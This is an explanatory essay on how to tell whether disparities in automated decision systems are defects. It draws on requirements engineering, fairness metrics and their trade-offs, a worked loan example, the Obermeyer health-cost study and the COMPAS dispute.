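# When unequal outcomes of automated systems count as defects, and who decides what correct behaviour is

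## What makes an outcome a defect

Automated systems help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, and some courts use them to estimate whether a person convicted of one crime will commit another. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program works out its decision rule from past cases instead of following one written by a person. Such systems often produce different results for different groups of people, or make more mistakes about one group than about another. A measured difference of either kind is called a disparity, whether or not it is wrong. A system has a defect when it departs from a requirement or a specification in a way that calls for correction. The requirement is what the system should achieve in the world, as stated by someone entitled to state it. The specification describes how the system must behave to meet that requirement.

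If a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 30% from another, one engineer there might call this a bug while a colleague says the model works as designed. If they agree on every number in the decision logs, more measurement will not end the argument, because they disagree about what the model should have done.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had a vocabulary for this kind of dispute well before learned models were common. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's function as what the system is intended to do. A failure is an event in which the service departs from that function. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. Suppose a programmer types a wrong constant into the code that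 converts weekly pay to annual income. The constant is a fault, and it lies dormant until someone with weekly pay applies. The applicant's stored income is then wrong, which is an error. If the system refuses the applicant because of that error when it should have approved them, it has failed. If the decision would have been the same anyway, the error causes no failure.

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the function. A system that "works as designed" can therefore still fail. They count omissions, misinterpretations and unwarranted assumptions as specification faults, and note that people may recognise the resulting failure only afterwards, from its consequences. They also write that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

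If a specification can be at fault whenever its results prove unacceptable, anyone who dislikes a result can allege a fault. The definition limits such claims by tying failure to an intended function, but it gives little help when the lender, the applicants and a regulator intend different things. Avižienis and colleagues refer to service that is unacceptable to the system's users, and by "user" they mean whoever receives the service. In a bank, that is most naturally the loan officer, and it is debatable whether a refused applicant counts.

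The taxonomy also includes deliberate faults made without malice. These generally come from trade-offs over performance, convenience or cost, and developers often recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong. A lender may have made such a fault if it declined to buy a costly data source knowing that its predictions for a smaller group would be less accurate.

A disparity also can't be seen in a single refusal, because it exists only across many decisions. Avižienis and colleagues use a separate term, dependability failure, for service failures that are more frequent or more harmful than is acceptable. That is closer to what the lender's engineers are arguing about, but it requires a stated acceptable level, which can itself be a mistake. Their example is a planned replacement for the ageing US air traffic control systems. The original specification allowed three seconds of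 complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 changed that to five minutes.

### Checking against the specification and against the need

Software engineers distinguish verification, which compares a system with its specification, from validation, which compares it with what people actually need. Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984) expresses the distinction as two questions, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats them.

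"Works as designed" is a claim about verification, but "it's a bug" could be about verification or validation, which is one reason the two engineers misunderstand each other. Pezzè and Young (2008) argue in *A Framework for Test and Analysis* that a specification should be precise enough to leave no room for disagreement about whether a given behaviour is acceptable, whereas validation "necessarily involves human judgment" and can end in honest disagreement. So if the engineers read the specification together and still disagree, either it is too vague to verify anything against or they are arguing about validation. Pezzè and Young add that a specification can be bad before anyone builds anything, because it is ambiguous or requires two properties that cannot both hold. The second flaw is a real risk here because some measures of equal treatment between groups conflict with one another.

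Learned models make verification harder. *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of Kästner's *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), argues that developers fit a model to observations without giving it a specification, so mistakes are unavoidable and it may not even be clear what counts as one. The same chapter treats fairness as a property of the whole system in its surroundings. What happens to loan applicants depends on the model's scores, the minimum score the lender sets for approval, and whether a person reviews the refusals.

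### Requirement, specification and the assumptions between them

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out in the 1990s how specification and need fit together. Zave traces the framework from a joint paper of 1992 to its mature form in 1997. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, divides the world into the machine, which the developers build, and the environment, into which they install it. Requirements concern the environment. The owner of a lift wants the car to stop level with the floor, and can express that wish without mentioning a computer. The machine, though, meets the environment at only a few points: it switches a motor on and off and receives signals from sensors in the shaft. A specification covers behaviour at those points and nowhere else. Facts about the environment have to bridge the gap, and the whole argument takes this form:

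D, S ⊢ R

D stands for the domain assumptions (Jackson writes E), S for the specification and R for the requirement. ⊢ means that R follows by deduction from D and S together. In the lift, S is "switch the motor off when the floor sensor comes on". D contains the facts that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor and that the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough to level. Jackson insists that the deduction use no other knowledge of the environment, so any further fact it depends on must be added to D, where somebody can check it.

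A valid deduction does not show that a system behaves correctly if D, the assumptions about the world, is false, and inspecting the code will not reveal the flaw. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, gives the case of a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The software infers this from engine speed, because the designers assume that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up, and the brake releases even though the driver does not want to set off. Van Lamsweerde thinks a serious incident at Warsaw airport may have had the same form. An Airbus A320 landed in the rain, and its braking logic perhaps relied on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. That assumption is false when a plane skids on a film of water.

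The lender's model is in much the same position as the handbrake. The lender cares about future repayment, but the model has only the application form. The 60% and 30% could arise at any of the three letters.

The requirement, R, can itself be wrong. Suppose the lender requires only that at most one approved loan in five goes unpaid. This requirement doesn't mention groups, so a model can meet it while splitting approvals very unequally between them. If that split is wrong, so is the requirement, and testing the model against it will never reveal the flaw. A requirement can also be impossible to meet. Jackson imagines a lift owner who wants the system to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can do this unless the owner changes the equipment. "Approve everyone who will repay and nobody else"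 is also impossible, at least until the lender finds much better information than an application form holds.

D includes the lender's assumption that the records of past borrowers are a good guide to present applicants, and equally good for both groups. If few past borrowers came from the second group, or the income field leaves out a kind of earnings common there, then D holds for the first group but fails for the second. The same specification that meets the requirement for the first group will then miss it for the second. Van Lamsweerde's advice to question every assumption in the argument is especially relevant to assumptions like this one, because people seldom write them down.

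For learned systems, Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* states explicitly that the domain assumptions, D, must include the claim that the training data are true and representative of the real world. Berry concludes that whether the formula holds is an empirical matter, even though it looks like pure logic. Van Lamsweerde points out that requirements of the form "in at least X% of cases" make these arguments much more complicated, and that engineers have few tools for them. Most requirements a lender could sensibly set have that form.

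The specification, S, can leave out something that R contains. The lender may require that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, while the specification sets a threshold and includes no condition on groups. Or the specification may be sound and the program may depart from it, as when the program uses the wrong constant for weekly pay and the errors fall mostly on applicants from one group. This second fault lies outside the formula, which assumes that the machine satisfies S, but it is the clearest case of a bug and the one that verification is best suited to catch. Software engineers use the term "fairness bug" for a flaw that makes a system's actual fairness differ from the fairness required of it, so the term applies only when R includes a fairness requirement.

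### Bias as deviation from a standard

"Bias" is the most common word in these disputes, and it usually implies blame. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) use an older, neutral sense of the word, in which bias is deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, such as the true value in a population, or it may be moral or legal. In the American figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on the standard and on how people come to enter the profession.

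One system can therefore meet one standard and breach another. Danks and London describe a learning program whose inputs include information that the law forbids using for that decision. Its predictions may match the statistics perfectly, but it still breaks the law. If the developers remove the forbidden input and it carried real information, the predictions will deviate from the statistics. No available version is then unbiased by every standard, and Danks and London doubt that "unbiased" still has a clear meaning in such a case. Developers can also accept a statistical bias deliberately. For example, they might train a system for allocating healthcare on data that reflect the distribution society ought to have, to avoid preserving an injustice.

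They distinguish five places where a bias can come from:

- The training data, as when developers train a self-driving car in Pittsburgh and sell it across the United States.
- The information that the algorithm uses or ignores.
- The processing itself, often by choice, since statisticians will accept a slightly biased estimator that is steadier on small samples.
- Use outside the intended setting, as when a hospital's system moves to a rural clinic with fewer resources.
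- Misreading of the output, for example when someone takes a score for a probability that it does not represent.

Which of these applies depends on the system's purpose. An American self-driving car would perform badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. Danks and London blame the transfer if the makers intended the car for America, and the training data if they intended it for the whole world, even though the car makes the same mistakes in both cases. In Jackson's terms, nobody can say which assumption failed without knowing what the makers set out to achieve.

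Danks and London conclude that the bare accusation of bias is "uninformative", because it leaves open which standard the system deviates from, by how much, and whether the deviation is objectionable all things considered. That is right for an engineer who has to change something, but a little harsh on people outside the company, who may have good grounds for complaint and no access to the design. Their complaint can be the first sign that a specification left something out. Danks and London also do not rank the standards, which they treat as a question about values that cannot be settled by technology alone. They expect that for some choices, such as how a self-driving car should divide risk between its passengers and people outside the car, any design will seem biased to somebody.

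### The loan example in figures

The lender example is invented, so its figures can be complete. The model does not take group membership as an input, so any difference in approvals between groups must come through the other information on the form.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Approved | 600 | 300 |
| Approved and repay | 480 | 240 |
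| Approved and do not repay | 120 | 60 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 120 | 60 |
| Refused and would not have repaid | 280 | 640 |

A real lender could not fill in the last two rows, because it never learns what a refused applicant would have done.

The model is predicting repayment, so an approval counts as flagging someone as a person who will repay. Four rates follow from the counts.

- The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property being predicted. It is 60% in group A and 30% in group B.
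- The true positive rate is the share of true cases that the system flags, here the share of people who would repay and who get a loan. It is 480 out of 600 in group A and 240 out of 300 in group B, or 80% in both.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the system flags. In group A, 400 people would not repay and 120 of them get a loan, which is 30%. In group B it is 60 out of 700, or about 8.6%.
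- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Of the approved applicants, 480 out of 600 repay in group A and 240 out of 300 in group B, which is again 80% in both.

None of these values is good or bad in itself. Berry gives the example of a program that searches 1,000 images for stop signs, which appear in 200 of them. The program returns 400 images, 190 of them correctly, so its true positive rate (which Berry calls by its older name, "recall") is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. That is a good result if people will sort through the output to assemble training pictures, because they have to look at only 400 images instead of 1,000. If the same program controlled a car's brakes, more than half of its alarms would be false, causing needless stops and rear-end collisions. Berry therefore makes the context of use part of the specification, along with the measures and the values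 they must reach.

Whether the lender's model is defective also depends on the requirement. Its precision is 80% for both groups, meaning one in five approved loans goes unpaid in each, so it just meets a requirement that no more than one in five should. If the requirement is instead that the lender approve equal shares of both groups, the model misses it by 30 percentage points.

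## Finding what the system was specified to do

Anyone judging the lender's model will want to read its specification first. The parts that programmers wrote by hand, such as the conversion of weekly pay, may have one, but the learned part usually has no specification that gives the right answer for each applicant.

### Why a learned model has no rule to check against

Kästner compares two functions. One returns the day after a given date. A few lines of text specify it completely, so a single wrong date is a bug, even if the developers decide it isn't worth fixing. The other takes a radiology image and some facts about a patient and returns whether the patient has cancer. Nobody can write down the rule that leads from the image to the right answer, so developers train a model instead. They have a general goal and a collection of images with known answers, and Kästner regards such examples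 as a partial or implicit specification at best.

Kästner concludes that one wrong prediction is not a bug in the usual sense, and nobody would reject a cancer model over one misclassified image. This is because no specification exists to compare the output with, not because of random noise, since most trained models always give the same output for the same input. Kästner therefore advises against the term "model bug" and wants developers to ask whether the model is good enough for its purpose, which is a question of validation.

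That leaves open whose purpose counts. Kästner likens training a model to requirements engineering, the work of finding out what people need from a system. When those needs conflict, the engineer looks for the specification that best fits the needs of most users, "or those of the important ...". A model can therefore fit most loan applicants well and a small group badly. Kästner acknowledges this danger in the lecture slides *Model Quality 1*, which list averages that ignore subpopulations among misleading quality measures. Kästner's argument also covers only single predictions. Refusing one applicant who would have repaid does not prove that the lender's model is defective, but a thousand such refusals concentrated in one group might.

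Berry thinks developers can specify such a system by stating how often it must be right. Human experts first classify a set of examples by hand, and their agreed answers become the "gold set". Each expert's recall (the true positive rate) and precision can then be measured against that set. Berry calls the averages humanly achievable recall and humanly achievable precision, and the system must match or beat both. Berry guesses that each is about 99% for spotting stop signs, but says this should be tested. If a machine does worse than people at a life-critical task, Berry would leave the task to people.

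Where staff check the output before anyone relies on it, Berry applies the human standard to the checked result and requires checking to take less time than doing the whole task by hand. The specification also includes any data the system needs and the relative importance of the measures, because raising one often lowers another. Berry admits that the verdict still takes judgement, for example when a system narrowly misses one figure and beats the rest.

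Neither Kästner nor Berry believes a document can specify the right output for every input. Berry adds written figures for the whole set of outputs, and an outsider can hold the lender to them.

Lending is a harder case than stop signs because people can say with authority whether an image contains a stop sign, but no loan officer knows whether an applicant will repay. Berry also accepts as correct what people do in practice "while trying to avoid bias". If loan officers have always been worse at recognising good borrowers in group B, a model that copies their performance meets the specification even though it is also worse at recognising them.

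A system can also meet a requirement for a single overall figure despite a gap between groups. The lender's model approves 720 of the 900 applicants who would repay, or 80%. A different model could also approve 720 of them, but with 570 of the 600 in group A (95%) and 150 of the 300 in group B (50%). Both models meet a requirement of 80% overall. Berry allows any measures that make sense to the people with a stake in the system, so a lender could set a figure for each group, provided someone thinks to include it.

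### Places to look for an unwritten requirement

Many lenders will have neither a rule nor a document of the kind Berry describes. A reviewer can still look in seven places for the developers' choices that determined what the model does. Those choices show what the developers built, which may differ from what the people entitled to set the requirement wanted.

The label is what the model learns to predict. The lender cares about repayment, but its records may contain only something narrower, such as whether a borrower ever fell 90 days behind. A borrower who fell behind once and then repaid in full counts as a bad risk under that label. The reviewer should write out the label's exact definition, look for people who meet the requirement but whom the label counts as failures, and check whether they are more common in one group than in another.

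The loss function is the formula for the total penalty that training is meant to minimize. It sets how heavily each kind of mistake counts relative to the others. Standard loss functions add up penalties over everyone in the data, so if group B supplies 5% of the records, a system can do badly on group B and still have a low total. The training code will show whether the developers gave extra weight to any mistakes or groups.

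When people supply the labels, the instructions to labellers are often the closest thing to a written rule. Suppose the lender's staff mark bank statements as "stable income" or "unstable income", and follow a guide that classes seasonal work as unstable. That instruction is a lending policy, whether or not a manager approved it. Cases on which labellers disagreed are also worth reading, because readers can learn from them which questions the guide left open.

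The model's measured accuracy applies only to the population that was sampled. The lender's records cover only people it approved in the past, so a reviewer should compare the sample with current applicants, separately for each group.

The threshold implies a view about costs. Suppose the score p is a reliable probability of repayment, the lender earns g on a repaid loan, and it loses l on an unpaid one. The expected gain from approving an applicant is

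p × g − (1 − p) × l

which is zero when l/g = p/(1 − p). A threshold of 0.75 therefore makes sense if an unpaid loan costs three times what a repaid one earns. If the accounts show that it costs only one and a half times as much, the break-even score is 0.6, and the lender is refusing profitable applicants for a reason that nobody has stated. Kästner warns that most models' scores are not reliable probabilities, so the reviewer has to check that before drawing any conclusion.

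The acceptance figure is the result the model had to reach before release. Berry remarks that the requirement is implicitly whatever the test data are used to check. If the team checked only overall accuracy, it applied no requirement about groups, even if the company has a fairness policy.

Documentation usually describes a system's purpose in words and includes little else. Kästner gives the example of a transcription function described only as returning the text spoken in an audio file. Nobody can tell from that description whether the function is good enough. Such descriptions are still useful because a reviewer can compare them with the label, and in a well-known medical case the two did not match.

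### A score for medical need that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm whose scores help American health systems decide which patients to consider for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Health systems use the scores because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can rarely examine how such products work, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later health records.

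The main sample came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but excluded race. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

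The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group, and this score was roughly calibrated for cost.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

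Both results can be true because equally ill patients did not cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons from earlier research, including poverty, which makes it harder for even insured people to get care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health", so a better cost model would not have closed the gap.

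"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" simulated a correction to estimate the effect on enrolment. The simulation replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those whom the hospital would put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is widely quoted, but the simulation relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict.

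The retraining experiment is a better guide to what a different label can do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. They used two thirds of the data for training, again without race, and tested the models on the rest. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each new score.

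| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model performs best on the label it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the three similar in overall performance, but a hospital that cared mainly about total spending might object that the chronic conditions model captures about a quarter less of it. The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

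Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, close to the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. Together, they tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

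### Program, specification or neither

The program predicted what its developers had trained it to predict, and nobody found a fault in it. A tester who compared its scores with the following year's bills would have passed it.

If the requirement was to direct help to the patients with the greatest medical need, ranking them by predicted cost meets it only under the domain assumption that equally ill patients cost about the same in both groups. That assumption was false, and an unwarranted assumption is a specification fault. The repair is consistent with a specification fault, since a new label removed most of the excess without a new algorithm.

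The programmes also exist to save money, but this is a weak defence of the system because total cost was a poor label for that purpose too. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the aim of saving money made cost a reasonable choice, and they note that the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to judge ten of the most widely used algorithms. But according to the evidence they cite, care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on things like primary care. A hospital that wanted to save money should therefore have preferred avoidable cost as its label. Black patients made up 21.0% of those selected by the avoidable cost model, compared with 14.1% for the total cost model.

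So this was a fault in the specification, at least when judged by the algorithm's stated goal. The new labels can also be criticised, because none of the labels measures who will benefit most from the programme, which is what a health system wants to know. The health system assumes that these are the people with the greatest needs.

### How teams write requirements in practice

Research suggests that many teams would struggle to produce even the documents a reviewer needs. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, followed one project over 15 months. The team was building a model to sort citizens' proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform, which had received more than 60,000. From 43 project records, including code, notebooks and meeting notes, the researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria. The team had formally recorded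 only 38 (40%) of these, and none of the 17 criteria for whether the project was worthwhile.

The label caused the most trouble. Several groups worked on a list of themes, and when it seemed nearly finished, someone responded, "that's not at all what I want". The team eventually adapted a vocabulary that the federal administration already used. A director on the government side considered it the best one available but not good, and described it as the language of the administration, not of the citizen. The team also had no agreed acceptance figure. One participant expected "a high hit rate" but said that the team had never defined it.

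Ferreira and colleagues found no substantive discussion of whether the model worked less well for some groups of citizens or some ways of writing. They treat this finding cautiously because their interview questions did not ask about bias and they interviewed no citizens. The study also covers a single project, and its first author was an engineer on the team. But its broad findings agree with an earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), which Ferreira and colleagues summarise. In that survey, project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work, mainly documented it in notebooks, and commonly reported unclear goals.

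Several proposals would have teams write down more of their requirements. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) favours PerSpecML, in which a team describes its system from several perspectives, including what the system should achieve and how the team will judge success. The same paper calls the field immature and the evidence for its methods scarce. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends turning requirements on data, such as their source, freshness and quality, into obligations that a team can test. The paper also describes a growing practice, for systems that use large language models, of encoding requirements in a form a computer can run, made up of reference examples, a scoring guide and rules about thresholds. This practice is close to Berry's idea and has the same weakness. If nobody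 puts examples from group B into the reference set, the specification contains nothing about group B.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, work in the opposite direction, using failures to discover what the requirements should have been. Their framework, REAL, which they presented at that year's requirements engineering conference in August, builds on Jackson and Zave's formula, D, S ⊢ R. A team searches for situations where the system violates a requirement and discards any outside the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Each remaining failure is evidence that the assumptions (D) are incomplete, that the requirement (R) is vague or unrealistic, or that the specification (S) does not deliver it. The team then revises whichever is at fault and searches again.

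Their demonstration happens to involve a disparity. In a driving simulator, a car had to brake for pedestrians, using a detector trained on a general collection of images. It recognised adults fairly reliably, but consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to brake. The requirement covered all pedestrians, so this was a defect and not merely a difference. Bennaceur and colleagues tried several repairs:

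- A larger detector was 17% more accurate by a standard measure but 28% slower, and at short distances the car braked too late.
- Retraining on 50 examples of failures made almost no difference.
- Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of children cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to none in normal weather.
- Leaving the detector alone and making the car brake gently at 30% confidence, and fully above 85%, cut collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs.

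They also revised the requirements, setting explicit limits on visibility and stating how strongly the car must brake when the detector is unsure.

These experiments were small, with as few as five runs for each type of pedestrian in fog, and did not compare REAL with any other way of handling requirements. They involved no real stakeholders, and Bennaceur and colleagues leave fairness requirements to future work. These omissions matter because the framework depends on someone deciding which failures to discard. Bennaceur and colleagues treated extreme fog as outside the car's intended conditions and children as inside them, and few people would argue with either decision. But a lender could use the same step to declare that its model is not intended for applicants with irregular earnings. If most of those applicants were in group B, their wrongful refusals would no longer count as failures,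 even though they still would not get loans.

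## Choosing which group measure is the requirement

A lender that wants to require equality between groups has to decide what should be equal. Researchers have proposed many measures, and the lender's model satisfies some and fails others on the same 2,000 applicants.

### The definitions, applied to the loan example

In the formulas below, P(approved | A) is the share of group A that the lender approves. Any further condition after the bar narrows the group, so P(approved | would repay, A) is the share the lender approves among members of group A who would repay.

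- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). The model approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so it fails.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B). Both are 80%, so the model passes.
- Equalized odds requires that and equal false positive rates as well: P(approved | would not repay, A) = P(approved | would not repay, B). These are 30% and 8.6%, so the model fails.
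- Equal precision, also called predictive parity, requires P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B). Both are 80%, so the model passes.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity. They objected that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. They also pointed out that it rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, a lender that approved exactly those people would fail the test. Demographic parity is still useful where law or policy calls for proportional numbers, as in some hiring and admissions. The American four-fifths rule compares selection rates as a ratio.

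Calibration applies to scores rather than decisions. It requires people with the same score to be equally likely to repay in both groups: P(would repay | score s, A) = P(would repay | score s, B) for every score s. A stricter version also requires this probability to equal s, so that 70% of people who score 0.7 repay. The loan table contains only decisions, but we can treat them as a score with two values. This score is not calibrated, because approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, but 30% of refused applicants in group A would have repaid, compared with 8.6% in group B. A finer score can be calibrated and still have unequal precision at a given threshold, because one group's approved applicants may mostly score just above the threshold while the other's score far above it.

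Individual fairness does not compare groups at all. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues start from the principle that a system should treat two people alike if they are alike for the task at hand. They assume a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for that task. For a loan, the condition is

|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.02 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most two percentage points. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule because two nearly identical applicants can fall on either side of it, where one is certain to be approved and the other is certain to be refused. To comply, a lender would have to decide partly at random near the threshold. Choosing the distance is a larger problem. Hardt and colleagues remark that a suitable one is hard to come up with, and whoever chooses it decides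 which differences between applicants matter. Once testers have a distance, they can automate some checks of individual fairness. The rule produces equal selection rates only if the two groups as a whole are close together by that distance.

### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an identity showing that the lender cannot equalise the false positive rates and keep everything else the same.

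Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN true cases, of which the system flags TPR × pN, where TPR is the true positive rate. It also contains (1 − p)N non-cases, of which the system flags FPR × (1 − p)N. If PPV ("positive predictive value") stands for precision, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, which gives

FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

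and, after rearranging,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.30. For group B it is 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.086. Both match the counts. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole gap in false positive rates comes from the base rates. When base rates differ, groups with equal precision and equal true positive rates must have unequal false positive rates, unless precision is perfect or the system flags no true cases.

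The lender can still choose which measure to give up. If it raises group B's false positive rate to 30% and keeps the true positive rate at 80%, the number of people it approves in that group who will not repay rises from 60 to 210, and precision there falls to 53%. If it lowers group A's false positive rate to 8.6% and keeps precision at 80%, the true positive rate in group A falls to 23%, and the lender turns away about 463 of the 600 people who would repay. Demographic parity at a 60% approval rate would mean 600 loans in group B, where only 300 people would repay.

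Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in the strict version.
- Balance for the positive class, meaning that true cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class, meaning that non-cases have the same average score in both groups.

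A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If v is the average score of true cases and u the average score of non-cases, then

p = p × v + (1 − p) × u

so u = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v). Balance requires the same u and v in both groups. But in the loan example u must be 1.5 × (1 − v) for group A and about 0.43 × (1 − v) for group B. Both can hold only if v is 1 and u is 0, which is perfect prediction.

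When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but it will not necessarily do so. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a score that is the same for everybody, which would be useless to a lender. Their theorem covers scores from human judges as well as from programs. In its approximate version, a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

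*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a formula for the total unfairness of a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not for each group. This total is a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the two kinds of imbalance. It equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the true cases and its share of the non-cases. Suppose the lender gives every approved applicant a score of 0.8 and every refused applicant 0.164, the overall repayment rates of the two sets. The mean squared error is then 0.147. Group A makes up 66.7% of the people who would repay and 36.4% of those who would not, a difference of 0.303, so the total is about 0.045. About three fifths of it is miscalibration among refused applicants. The rest arises because people who would not repay have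 higher scores in group A than in group B.

A change that does not affect accuracy can therefore only move unfairness from one measure to another, while better prediction reduces the total. So the lender has a reason to look for better information before it argues about measures. But the terms in the sum can be positive or negative and can cancel, so a small total does not prove that each term is small. A weaker requirement can also reduce the conflict. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines Spanning, a weaker condition related to calibration that is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

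### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems appeared during a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. The company Northpointe built it to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. COMPAS uses a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment, housing and drug use, but not race. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

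In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and in a random sample of 400 they found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, because Northpointe's own guide described the score as a prediction over that period. They calculated error rates for the 7,214 people with two full years of records, treating any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The table shows the Black and white defendants among them.

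| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the system misses, or 1 − TPR. ProPublica based its complaint on both error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely to have had a low score.

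Northpointe replied that these were the wrong measures, because a judge who sees a medium or high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend. In the table, that likelihood is similar for both groups, at 63% and 59%. The criminologist Anthony Flores and two colleagues added that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that at each score, Black and white defendants were rearrested at about the same rate.

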